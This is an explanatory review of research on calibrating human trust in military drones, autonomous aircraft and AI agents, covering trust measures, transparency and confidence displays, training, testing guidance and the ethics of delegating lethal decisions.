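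Researchers usually count overrides and checks as signs of distrust. How often people check also depends on the penalty for checking, which some experimenters set at 30 seconds per check. Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that people with too little to do may check routinely. A bored drone operator could therefore look more distrustful than a busy one who trusts the drone equally.

Response times are even harder to interpret. An operator who accepts advice at once probably trusts it more than one who thinks it over. But if a drone drifts off course, an operator who trusts it may take longer to intervene because she was not watching. A delay could therefore mean distrust in the first case and overtrust in the second. Kohn and colleagues found the evidence on reaction times mixed.

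Averages also leave out the order of events. An operator who accepted four of the software's five labels has an acceptance rate of 0.8 whether she rejected the first, before she knew the software, or the last, just after it had made a mistake. One solution is to collect trust ratings repeatedly and measure the area under their curve, a method that Rezaei Khavas and colleagues trace to work on remotely operated robots. By this measure, someone who distrusted a robot for an hour and began to trust it only in the last minute scores lower than someone who trusted it throughout.

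### Pilots' eyes and heartbeats

People tend to look more often at automation they distrust. An eye tracker can record their gaze many times a second without interrupting them with questions. But gaze is useful only when there is something to monitor, and it can be hard to interpret. A pilot may look away from the autopilot because she trusts it or because a missile warning has come on.

The Air Combat Evolution programme, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, studied pilots' trust in software that flies dogfights. According to Scielzo and Lin, it assessed trust from eye tracking and from how pilots used the interface to the AI. Researchers from the University of Iowa and Collins Aerospace, which both supported this work, also tried such measures in real aircraft. In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022), Highland, Schnell and colleagues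 had nine pilots fly nine live scenarios each. An autonomous agent controlled the aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot monitored the agent and managed other parts of the mission. The researchers recorded how often pilots switched the autonomy off, how much they cross-checked it, and their mental workload.

Highland and colleagues compared these signals with conventional trust ratings, but left it to future work to classify the trust as appropriate, too high or too low. A pilot's gaze is not enough to make that judgment, because it also depends on how reliable the autopilot is. Checking the autopilot every two seconds is overcautious if it never errs, but sensible if it sometimes steers the aircraft toward the ground.

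*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), an experiment partly funded by the DARPA programme, also measured pilots' gaze, head position, workload and trust during live combat manoeuvres with simulated autonomy. A system meant to help pilots divide their attention raised both their trust in the autonomy and their performance on other tasks. The extra trust improved calibration only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before.

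Heart rate is less promising. The metal shell of Scielzo and Lin's simulator interfered with their wireless wristbands, and they had usable data only for pilots. During the mission, pilots received reports on whether they had identified targets correctly. Scielzo and Lin compared heart rates in the 30 seconds before and after each report with heart rates during the rest of the mission. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Half of each window also came before the pilot heard the report. Any change could reflect excitement, effort or relief as easily as trust. Kohn and colleagues advise against using heart-rate variability or sweating as a main measure of trust until researchers have validated them further.

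### When answers and actions disagree

Trust ratings and reliance usually rise together, but *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* notes that the strength of the relationship varies widely. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) found no relationship in a military experiment, described in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. The 17 US Army aviators in the study handled four simulated tasks at once, including radio communications and tracking a target. They could hand any task to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance slipped. After each of four five-minute trials, they completed Jian and colleagues' trust questionnaire.

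The aviators' scores did not predict how long they left the automation on, whether they handed over tasks unprompted, or whether they followed prompts. The kind of task mattered much more. They chose to delegate resource management in 59 of 68 cases but communications in only 25. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high. They may simply have wanted help with the tasks that needed constant attention, but a commander who saw only the logs might conclude that they trusted the automation with resource management and distrusted it with communications.

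Seventeen aviators are too few to rule out a moderate link between trust and use. Ranes and colleagues did find that scores on a general questionnaire about trusting technology predicted scores on Jian and colleagues' questionnaire. The aviators' answers were therefore consistent across the two questionnaires, but neither predicted what they did.

The aviators also used the automation about equally whether it was 70 or 90 percent reliable. This does not necessarily mean their trust was poorly calibrated. If even the less reliable version did better than a pilot handling four tasks, they were right to use either version. Five minutes may also have been too short to notice the difference.

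*Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023) reports a related gap among the American public. Its authors include Lushenko, who later surveyed the war college officers. In October 2022, 1,008 people read descriptions of AI used for armed drones, surgery, policing, cars or social media moderation, with the system's autonomy, precision and regulation varied at random. They rated from 1 to 5 whether they supported each use and whether they trusted it. Support exceeded trust in every field. Kreps and colleagues call this willingness to use AI beyond one's trust in it a "trust paradox".

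The gap for armed drones was 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a fifth of a point on the original scale. It was statistically significant but small. The gap varied little across the five fields, from 0.045 for social media to 0.059 for police surveillance. It was 0.052 for systems under full human control and 0.049 for fully autonomous ones. If distrust of machines acting alone caused the paradox, the gap should have been larger for the autonomous systems. A gap this uniform could come partly from how people answer the two questions, since "trust" may sound like a stronger commitment than "support".

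The survey also compared two attitudes and did not measure behaviour. Someone can support the army's use of armed drones without ever having to depend on one. Kreps and colleagues then ran a second experiment on possible reasons, including fear of missing out, a belief that benefits outweigh risks, and hope that the technology will improve, but they acknowledge that it did not study the paradox directly. They mainly analysed why people were less favourable to AI that replaces human judgement in social media moderation, so the gap for drones remains unexplained. Like the soldier ordered to follow the mine-clearing robot, people may have reasons other than trust for accepting a machine.

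### Armed robots and the "battle buddy"

Most trust scales come from research with civilians who were not working near weapons. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) set out to write a questionnaire for soldiers who use armed robots. They worked at the US Army's Armaments Center as part of a Pentagon effort to measure calibrated trust. They collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events.

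| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned two missions without robots, then with the armed drones and quadrupeds expected by 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled equipment, watched four drone systems in live drops and heard why some things failed |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and quadruped |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks |
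| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a quadruped and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Used a drone that dropped training rounds (18 soldiers) or an armed quadruped (6) |

The researchers built the virtual environment partly from mistakes that people and machines had made in the earlier exercises. At several events, soldiers answered the questionnaire before training, after training and after using the machines. Comparing their answers could show how experience changed their trust.

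The researchers wrote questions comparing the AI with a "battle buddy", the comrade a soldier looks out for and depends on, with help from two experienced soldiers at West Point. The questions covered staying hidden, avoiding friendly fire, giving covering fire, guarding a flank, and carrying out orders to kill without constant supervision. Soldiers answered on a scale from 1 to 5, marked statements true or false, and briefly explained their answers.

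The comparison has an advantage over Jian and colleagues' statements, because a soldier deciding whether to let a robot guard her flank needs to know whether it would do the job better than the person available. But the answer also depends on how much she trusts that person, so the same robot could score well with a soldier who thinks her buddy is careless and badly with one who trusts hers completely.

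Mezzacappa and colleagues then tested the questionnaire with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer in similar ways. They used the answers from the virtual environment, the mock battles and the engineering event, which together involved 67 soldiers. If the questions had measured trust well, they should have formed groups that made sense as parts of it. The analysis produced four:

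- whether the device follows the mission plan and works
- whether it is negligent or dangerous
- how it compares with a soldier
- an odd group of positive questions about trust that counted negatively in the model

The researchers concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust". They suspected that some questions were confusing or "double-barreled", meaning that one question covered two things at once. For example, a soldier who thinks a robot follows orders but does not avoid friendly fire could not give one clear answer to a question that combines the two.

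The first three groups are less troubling than the fourth, because a soldier can reasonably think that a robot works, that it is dangerous, and that her buddy would still be worse. The fourth group is hard to explain under any theory of trust. Sixty-seven soldiers is also a small sample for this method, and they answered questions about different machines, so some groups may reflect differences between a drone and a quadruped.

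Equipment failures disrupted the live-fire event. Three groups of soldiers were to use drones that performed with varying success, but the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. Soldiers were also to fire live rounds at static targets with the quadruped, but it malfunctioned first. Only four of its six users managed to zero the weapon (adjust its aim) and complete a round of practice.

Mezzacappa and colleagues report no trust scores from the loss of the drones or any other event, though they call the loss "an important data point on Soldier trust". Showing how the breakdowns affected trust would require comparing the soldiers' answers before and after them. The soldiers might have lost faith in the drones, or they might have blamed the rough handling of a test.

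The paper instead offers a method and a large archive. Researchers spent a month with soldiers before, during and after the mock battles, put audio recorders and body cameras on them, and filmed them as they planned missions and argued over the results. They also held focus groups. The analysis was still under way in 2025. These recordings may eventually be more useful than the questionnaire, because they could show behavior that a soldier might not mention on a form, such as sending a second drone to check on the first.

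### Setting trust against capability

Researchers cannot tell from any of these measures alone whether trust is calibrated. They also need to measure what the machine can do, separately in each condition where people will use it. In an invented example, testers show an operator 200 vehicles that the software has labelled, half of them in clear air and half in smoke. The testers know what each vehicle really is.

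| | Right label, accepted | Right label, rejected | Wrong label, accepted | Wrong label, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Smoke | 60 | 5 | 25 | 10 |

The software was right 95 percent of the time in clear air and 65 percent in smoke. Before each half of the test, the testers asked the operator what percentage of labels she expected to be right, and she said 95 for clear air and 90 for smoke. Her trust was therefore accurate in clear air and 25 points too high in smoke. The testers should average the sizes of these errors, 0 and 25, which gives 12.5 points. If they kept the plus and minus signs, overtrust in one condition could cancel undertrust in another.

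Her behaviour needs a separate score. The number of labels she should have accepted depends on what else she could have done, so comparing the 85 percent she accepted in smoke with the software's 65 percent accuracy is not enough to find that number. If she could have sent the scout from the earlier example, she should have accepted only labels with at least an 88 percent chance of being right. The labels she accepted in smoke were right 71 percent of the time (60 out of 85), so unless she could pick out a more reliable group among them, she should have sent the scout to all 85, including the 60 the software got right. Counting only the 25 wrong labels would therefore make her judgement look better than it was.

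It also matters whether trust is rated as a percentage. Scielzo and Lin's pilots rated their trust from 1 to 5, and nobody can say whether 3.8 is too high for a system with a given accuracy. Such ratings can show that trust rises when the machine improves and falls when it gets worse, but not whether the level of trust is appropriate.

Capability can be harder to measure than trust. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust* quotes a contractor on the dogfighting programme who described comparing pilots' trust with the autonomy's capabilities as the next step. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, propose that Pentagon testers score trustworthiness with checklists of good development practice, such as whether future users helped to set the requirements and whether developers defined the limits of safe operation.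 The answers can help testers decide what to examine, but a carefully developed drone may still fail in smoke, and the checklists do not give an accuracy figure to compare with an operator's expectation.

Small trials have wide margins of error. With 100 vehicles in smoke, the software's measured accuracy of 65 percent has a margin of about 9 points either way, so the operator's expectation of 90 was clearly too high. With 20 vehicles, the margin grows to about 21 points, and testers could not confidently call an expectation of 80 overtrust. A live-fire trial that ends when every drone has broken will probably not produce even 20 drops in each kind of weather.

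## Bringing trust into line through design, training and testing

Suppose a test shows that an operator expects 90 percent of a drone's labels to be right in smoke, when only 65 percent are. Her army could change what the drone shows her, or train her in smoke until she has seen enough wrong labels to expect them. Neither will help unless somebody has tested the software in smoke. Konaev and colleagues found that defence researchers had mostly tried to "build trust into the system", for instance by making machines more transparent or reliable, and had paid less attention to human-machine teams. They concluded that better machines are necessary but not sufficient for calibrated trust.

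### Showing what the machine is doing and why

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the best-known military model of transparency in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). They built on a theory by the engineer Mica Endsley, which defines situation awareness as perceiving what is there, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next. In Chen's model, a machine's display should help its operator perceive, understand and predict the machine's behavior.

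When a drone is searching a wood for a rocket launcher, a Level 1 display shows what the drone is doing, such as flying to the eastern edge of the wood. Level 2 adds the reason, such as fresh tyre tracks leading there. Level 3 adds what the software expects and how uncertain it is, such as that the drone should arrive in six minutes but low cloud may force it to turn back. If the operator knows that her own battalion's trucks made the tracks, she can see from Level 2 that the plan is based on a mistake. She could not see this from Level 1 alone, because it doesn't show the reason for the drone's route.

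Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, including Chen, tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle with help from software that recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. They completed three blocks of eight missions, one block with Level 1 information, one with Levels 1 and 2, and one with all three. In each block, the first-choice plan was wrong for three missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, so a participant who always accepted it would have been right 62.5 percent of the time.

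As the display showed them more information, participants performed better and trusted the software more. They took no longer to decide and their workload did not increase, although earlier studies had found that transparency required more time and effort.

That increase in trust is harder to interpret than the improvement in performance. The software was right five times out of eight at every level, so the ratings should not have changed if trust depended only on accuracy. Participants may have rated the software higher because it was more useful when they could see which plans to reject, which would be reasonable. But they may also just have been impressed by a fuller display.

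The experiment also concerned errors that an operator can find by comparing the machine's reasons with what she knows. But when a camera mistakes a tractor for a launcher, the display may show only that the object's shape matched, which gives her nothing to compare. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider evidence as promising but incomplete. Transparency tends to improve people's awareness of the situation and their use of automation, but some displays demand more mental effort, and the effects vary from task to task. An operator supervising twelve drones may also not have time to read the reasons each one gives.

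### Showing how sure the machine is

A single number is quick to read, and the simplest one to give is the machine's overall reliability. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Wang and others in which people who knew the reliability of a combat identification aid trusted it and relied on it more than people who did not. However, an overall figure cannot help anyone decide which of the machine's answers to accept.

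In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a display that showed how confident a decision aid was at each moment. Thirty flight instructors each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability. Those who also saw the display had fewer stalls caused by ice, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy better.

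In the drone example, the benefit comes from knowing which labels to accept without sending the scout. Suppose the software is right 70 percent of the time in smoke, and the scout is right 90 percent of the time. As before, a wrong label costs 100 and using the scout costs an extra 2, so the operator should accept only labels with at least an 88 percent chance of being right. If she knows only the software's overall accuracy in smoke, she sends the scout to every vehicle there, at an expected cost of 12 each. Now suppose the software shows her which labels are more reliable, and 40 percent of its labels in smoke are 97 percent likely to be right while the rest are only 52 percent likely. She accepts the more reliable group at an expected cost of 3 each and sends the scout to the others, which reduces the average cost to 8.4.

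The gain disappears if the software is overconfident. If labels marked 97 percent are right only 80 percent of the time, accepting them leads to an average loss of 20 each, and she would do better to ignore the display and send the scout. Testers therefore have to check the confidence figures as carefully as the labels. An enemy who disguises a launcher well may cause the software to give a wrong label with a high confidence figure.

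### Cues that appear only when reliance looks wrong

People also stop noticing a number that is always on the screen. In an experiment by Okamura and Yamada, participants using a drone simulator chose whether to inspect a road for potholes themselves or leave it to the drone, whose automatic inspection became less reliable in bad weather. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) reports that a constantly visible reliability indicator did not stop participants from over-relying on the automation, but an additional signal did when it was triggered by choices that suggested overtrust.

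That method waits for people to make the wrong choice. Fukuchi and Yamada tried to predict the choice instead. Their program, Pred-RC, estimates the probability *p* that an AI will succeed at the next task and the probability *r* that the person will give it the task. It estimates *r* twice, with and without a cue showing the AI's confidence, and calculates the gap between *r* and *p* each time. It shows the cue only if doing so should narrow the gap by more than a set threshold. With invented figures and a threshold of .10, it would work like this:

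| | Smoke | Clear air |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the AI succeeds (*p*) | .30 | .95 |
| Probability that she relies on it without a cue | .80 | .90 |
| Probability that she relies on it with a cue | .40 | .95 |
| Gap without a cue | .50 | .05 |
| Gap with a cue | .10 | .00 |
| Improvement from the cue | .40 | .05 |
| Decision | Show it | Leave it out |

Fukuchi and Yamada tested Pred-RC with distorted-text puzzles of the kind websites use to block bots. Participants decided for each of 60 images whether to read it themselves or let an AI do so. The AI could read half of the images and did better on the styles it had trained on. They built the prediction model from the choices of 151 people who saw cues at random, and it predicted choices with 81.6 percent accuracy.

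Another 52 people then worked with Pred-RC. The researchers scored how well participants gave the AI the images it could read and kept the others for themselves. Scores fell with fewer cues when the cues appeared at random, but changed little with Pred-RC. In one successful run, a participant saw the AI's confidence on the first image (.89) and let it read that image and the next three without further cues. The participant then saw low confidence figures (.09 and .21) and correctly took over.

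The evidence is preliminary. The researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two groups, because the people who saw random cues came from the earlier data collection. About two-fifths of the recruits in each round were also excluded after failing a comprehension test, so the results may not apply to soldiers who misunderstand a new machine but sometimes have to work with it anyway.

Pred-RC's goal also suits these puzzles better than it would suit many military tasks. The AI's estimated chance of success was usually close to either 0 or 100 percent, so matching reliance to that estimate meant nearly always making the right choice. If software has a 70 percent chance of being right about a vehicle, relying on it 70 percent of the time makes no sense. A military version would need to compare *p* with the threshold for delegation.

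Selective cues create another risk, because an operator may learn to assume that she can safely rely on the robot whenever no warning appears. If the program wrongly predicts that she will be careful, it won't show the cue when she needs it. Designers could reduce this risk by letting her check the confidence figure at any time.

### Training people to expect failures

Training can prepare operators before they have to make such decisions under fire. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports former US Air Force secretary Frank Kendall's view that simulations and exercises will be key to building operators' trust in collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), which are unmanned jets designed to fly with crewed fighters. But operators could come to overtrust the aircraft if they always perform well in exercises, so the content of the training matters.

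*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested the effect of practising with an aid that sometimes fails. Twenty-four people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some of them saw the aid make rare mistakes. They were later less complacent, checking more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses than the others did, though still not all of it. The people who had checked least tended to be the ones who followed a wrong diagnosis.

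Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of training in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*. They formed 30 teams of three to operate a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. One member of each team was a researcher's assistant posing as an autonomous agent. Some teams learned about the agent's shortcomings, others practised exchanging information at the right time, and a control group did neither. The researchers then made the automation and the agent fail during missions.

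Teams that had learned about the agent's shortcomings reported steadier trust, but they performed no better than the control group. Teams that had practised communication photographed targets faster and overcame more of the agent's failures. Knowing that a machine will sometimes fail may keep a crew from giving up on it, but the crew also needs to know what to do when it fails. An operator who expects wrong labels in smoke still has to practise calling the scout and quickly describing the vehicle to him.

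Trainers can use simulation to show an operator a thousand vehicles in smoke in one afternoon, far more than she might see in a month of real missions, but they cannot simulate a deception that nobody has thought of. CNAS (2024), a Washington research institute, recommended that test plans specify how testers will validate their simulations, especially for systems that enemies will try to deceive. Trainers also need evidence that a simulation is valid if they use it to teach people how much to trust a machine.

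### F-16 pilots and automatic recovery

Some of the best evidence from real operations concerns the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS. The F-16 has a pilot aboard, but the system is relevant to unmanned machines because it takes control without the pilot's approval. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, perhaps because he has passed out in a hard turn, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. A conscious pilot can override it.

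Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. After the first year, they found that pilots generally accepted and trusted the automatic ground collision avoidance system, though with what the researchers called healthy scepticism. Reliable performance, including reports of lives saved, supported that trust. A save is unusually persuasive because the flight data show how close the aircraft came to the ground and the pilot can tell the squadron about it, whereas a surveillance drone's successes are rarely so clear.

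False activations could have had the opposite effect. A sudden pull-up during low-level flying would disturb the pilot, who might then switch the system off. Its designers therefore put avoiding harm and unnecessary interference ahead of preventing every possible crash. When faults occurred, pilots tended to blame the hardware, which helped preserve their trust in the system. That was reasonable if a sensor had failed, but it would be dangerous if the fault lay in the software, because replacing the sensor would not stop the fault from recurring.

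Ho and colleagues also concluded that transparency could change how pilots fly in operations. Two arrow-shaped marks on the pilot's display move towards each other as an automatic recovery approaches. A pilot might, for example, routinely use these marks to judge how low he can safely go, even though the system is meant for emergencies.

These were interviews, so they are better evidence of what pilots thought than of how well calibrated their trust was. Auto-GCAS also has an easier job than a drone looking for targets, because terrain is fixed and mapped, while an enemy may try to deceive the drone. Pilots don't need to watch the system because they are already trying not to crash. An operator supervising a targeting drone has to keep looking for its errors, which gets harder as the errors become rarer.

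### When reliable machines make people careless

People tend to monitor automation less closely as it becomes more reliable, which researchers call complacency. Mehrotra and colleagues describe early work by Knee and Schryver, who attributed overtrust and undertrust partly to machines that performed consistently on tasks their operators did not fully understand. These operators might come to accept a machine's actions without question, particularly if they lacked training or had no active part in running it.

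Some of this inattention is rational, as the calculations about the burden of checking showed. But an operator may lose the ability to check when it matters. Richard and colleagues cite research showing that more automation usually improves routine performance and lowers workload, but makes people worse at recovering from its failures. A person who has only been watching detects a failure later, then needs time to work out what is happening before she can intervene. In studies of remote supervision, the time available was often a better predictor than experience of how well people took over.

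She may not learn from her own experience that the software makes mistakes, either. If it is right 99.5 percent of the time, the probability that she sees no errors in her first 200 labels is .995 to the power of 200, or about 37 percent. More than a third of operators could therefore conclude, without anyone misleading them, that the software was perfect.

Commanders could look for complacency in the rate at which operators approve recommendations, but Richard and colleagues point out that this rate rises both when a system improves and when approving becomes a habit. If an operator approves 99 of 100 labels, the software may have made one error, which she caught, or ten, of which she caught one. Richard and colleagues recommend measuring how often operators reject recommendations and recording why, but that would not distinguish these two cases unless someone also knew which labels were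 wrong.

A commander could test whether an operator notices the software's errors by inserting some deliberately, as airport security services do when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The commander could add five wrong labels to every 200 on archived video and count how many the operator catches. This would give the operator more practice at finding errors and the commander an estimate of her detection rate. The software would have to reveal each planted error as soon as she responded, or she would start to distrust it for mistakes it had not made. Nobody should plant a false target in a live mission, where someone might fire at it.

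Operators can also do the automated task manually from time to time. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found that people detected more automation failures after a short period of manual control. A drone operator could label every vehicle herself for ten minutes each hour. This would be slower, and she might make more errors than the software would in that time, so she should do it where mistakes do little harm or another person can correct them.

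### Explanations that support wrong answers

Requiring the machine to explain its answers may not prevent careless approval, because people can find an explanation convincing even when the answer is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and solved logic questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether or not they were correct, and did not make the human-AI teams more accurate than showing the AI's confidence did.

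Richard and colleagues similarly warn that explanations can worsen over-reliance, especially if they take effort to read or only make an answer seem more plausible. Suppose the software labels a tractor as a launcher and highlights its long raised arm. The highlight gives the operator a reason to believe the label and draws her attention away from the farm tools behind it. She may feel she has checked the label because she looked at the evidence the software selected.

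An explanation is more useful if it makes an independent check quicker. The software could show the tractor from another angle, put a picture of a real launcher beside it, or list the launcher features it could not find. Designers can also have the system ask for the operator's answer before showing the machine's, so that agreement is some evidence that both are right. This takes time, and she would still have to decide which answer to trust when the two differed, so the method suits a planned strike better than defence against an incoming missile.

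The right test of an explanation is whether it helps people accept the machine's correct plans and reject its wrong ones. Mercado and colleagues could test this because their experiment included wrong plans. A trial in which the machine is always right can show only that people like the explanations, and a display that leads people to trust wrong plans would look successful because it raised trust ratings.

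### What developers and testers have to establish

In 2023, the Pentagon and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). There were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI when Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* was published. CaTE's task was to develop them and to help ensure that systems were safe and reliable before soldiers received them. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI and autonomy, said that people had to understand what a system could and could not do to use it responsibly.

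CaTE published a guidebook on 11 April 2025 for developers and testers of lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice wrote it, according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), a page of research notes. They recommend ways to build and test such weapons, and to verify that the weapons meet their requirements and suit their intended use. They want developers and testers to consider the operator's trust as well as the weapon's trustworthiness. A weapon could pass every accuracy test and still be unsafe to field if its operators believed it could recognise targets it had never encountered.

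The guidebook, as quoted in *CaTE Guidebook provides recommendations on discussing, designing, and integrating trust* (2026), defines calibrated trust as a process in which people try to reach an appropriate level of trust based on a machine's strengths and weaknesses. Most researchers use the term for the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Treating it as a process is more useful for machines that change, because it implies that operators must keep adjusting their trust after the initial training. Companion guides cover how to design human-machine teams and what to include in a strategy for testing them.

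Testers also need a sound way to measure the operator's trust, and CaTE had not yet produced one. Its work included the soldier questionnaire by Mezzacappa and colleagues, which turned out not to measure trust clearly.

In its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the Department of Defense asks testers to establish when a system performs effectively, when it is ineffective or unsafe, and when its performance is uncertain. For the drone in smoke, that means recording both the conditions in which the software failed and those nobody has tried. An operator could then get a warning when the drone flew into falling snow, even if no one knew how accurate its labels would be there. The department also counts a machine's ability to report problems it cannot handle as part of its trustworthiness.

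Testers should examine the displays for everyone who needs to understand the machine, including commanders, maintainers and teammates. They should test the machine with and without human intervention, including cases where the designers expected someone to step in and nobody did. For example, if a drone needs its operator to confirm a target while she is busy with another drone, the test should show whether the first drone waits, goes home or attacks. The officials also warn, citing Hawley's work on Patriot, that putting someone at the controls does not guarantee human judgement.

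These instructions do not fully cover the people who work with the machines. The Department of Defense acknowledges that its models and measures for teams of people and autonomous machines are not yet comprehensive or mature. It expects military leaders to deal with differences in people's training and personality, while testers concentrate on the machine. Its guidebook also cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If an army required a minimum trust score before fielding a drone, everyone involved would have a reason to raise the score, whether or not the drone was trustworthy.

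Starting early helps because a display is easier to change before the machine is finished. In separate guidance on systems that use AI, the Department of Defense (2025) recommended involving testers from the beginning of development. CNAS also wanted test plans to include how testers would communicate results to everyone concerned. Operators need those results to adjust their trust to the machine's weaknesses.

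### Doctrine, training and permissions for AI agents

The newest systems, AI agents, make it harder to keep test results up to date. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own sources and tools. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices and found that such agents weaken the assumptions behind established testing methods. An agent that remembers earlier missions may behave differently next week even if nobody has updated it. A change in its priorities may reflect new intelligence or a misunderstanding of the commander's intent, and an outside observer may not be able to tell which.

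Richard and colleagues therefore recommend approving agents for narrow roles under stated conditions, continuing to monitor them, and setting dates or events after which the evidence expires. A commander might allow an agent to rank reconnaissance photographs in one region until its developer changes the model or the enemy changes its camouflage. That approval would not extend to choosing targets.

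The US Air Force has been moving towards wider use of AI. It published a doctrine note on AI in April 2025 (JBSA News, *Air Force releases new doctrine note on artificial intelligence*, 2025). In the *DAF AI Strategy*, leaders of the Department of the Air Force called for an urgent shift from deliberate experimentation to use across the whole service. In September 2026, Tucker (2026) reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions. But training could make airmen comfortable by showing them only what agents do well, which would not calibrate their trust.

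Permissions can limit the harm from overtrust, since an operator cannot delegate a task that the software is not allowed to perform. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* quotes Major General Luke Cropsey, who managed the Air Force's command-and-control programmes. He favoured restricting what AI does, at least at first, and argued that people can check the results of a narrow task because they still have a fairly good intuition for what those results should look like. But an agent may do a narrow task so consistently that people stop checking.

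The speed of attacks is likely to create pressure to loosen the restrictions. At an Air Force conference in September 2026, Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, said that trust was crucial when airmen had only seconds to respond to a mass of drones. In *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026), he describes people starting in the loop and eventually moving outside it. Epirus sells counter-drone weapons, so it would benefit from that change. If the Air Force makes this change, operators will no longer be able to correct individual errors, and their trust will have to depend on tests completed before the attack and on limits that somebody else has set.

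## Whether trust can justify delegating lethal decisions

An operator outside the loop has to decide before launch whether to let a weapon choose its own targets, and she may not be able to correct its choice afterwards. The Defense Science Board thought distrust was what held armed forces back from allowing this, which might suggest that well-founded trust is enough to justify it. Heather Roff and David Danks argued, however, that soldiers had no way to develop the kind of trust they would need.

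### Roff and Danks's argument

The argument that Roff and Danks (2018) make in *Trust but Verify* has four premises:

1. People can trust a tool if it is predictable and reliable.
2. A truly autonomous weapon will not be predictable enough in war, where conditions are complex and keep changing.
3. Soldiers would therefore need the deeper trust they place in one another, which rests on understanding the weapon's values, beliefs and dispositions.
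4. The ways in which armed forces acquire weapons, train with them and deploy them prevent soldiers from developing that trust.

The slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, distinguish two attitudes, "thin" and "thick" trust. A soldier has thin trust in her rifle because she knows what it will do in familiar conditions. She has thick trust in a squad mate because she knows why he acts as he does. If children run into the street during a firefight, she expects him to stop shooting, even if the two of them never trained for it.

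Roff and Danks were writing about weapons that select and attack targets, respond to changes in their surroundings, and make plans that go beyond their immediate goal. They thought such weapons probably belonged to the near future. According to the Ukrainian account, the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia selected its target, but nothing in the account suggests that it could plan in this way. Thin trust is still the right standard for weapons that cannot.

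The first premise is sound, as long as "reliable" means reliable in the conditions at hand. The other three are more open to dispute.

### Whether limits can restore predictability

In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of a robot ordered to clear a room of hostile forces. The person who sends it does not know how it will move through the room or whom it will consider hostile. Only the uncertainty about whom it will consider hostile is a serious reason for distrust. Danks himself says that what matters is whether the robot predictably does what the user intended. A robot could take a surprising route and still never shoot an unarmed person. The second premise is therefore true only if war makes the weapon's choice of targets unpredictable, and a commander can reduce that unpredictability by restricting where, when and against what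 it may fire.

A UN group of governmental experts (GGE) discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has listed such restrictions. It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, would have states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The weapon should also be unable to change these limits significantly by itself.

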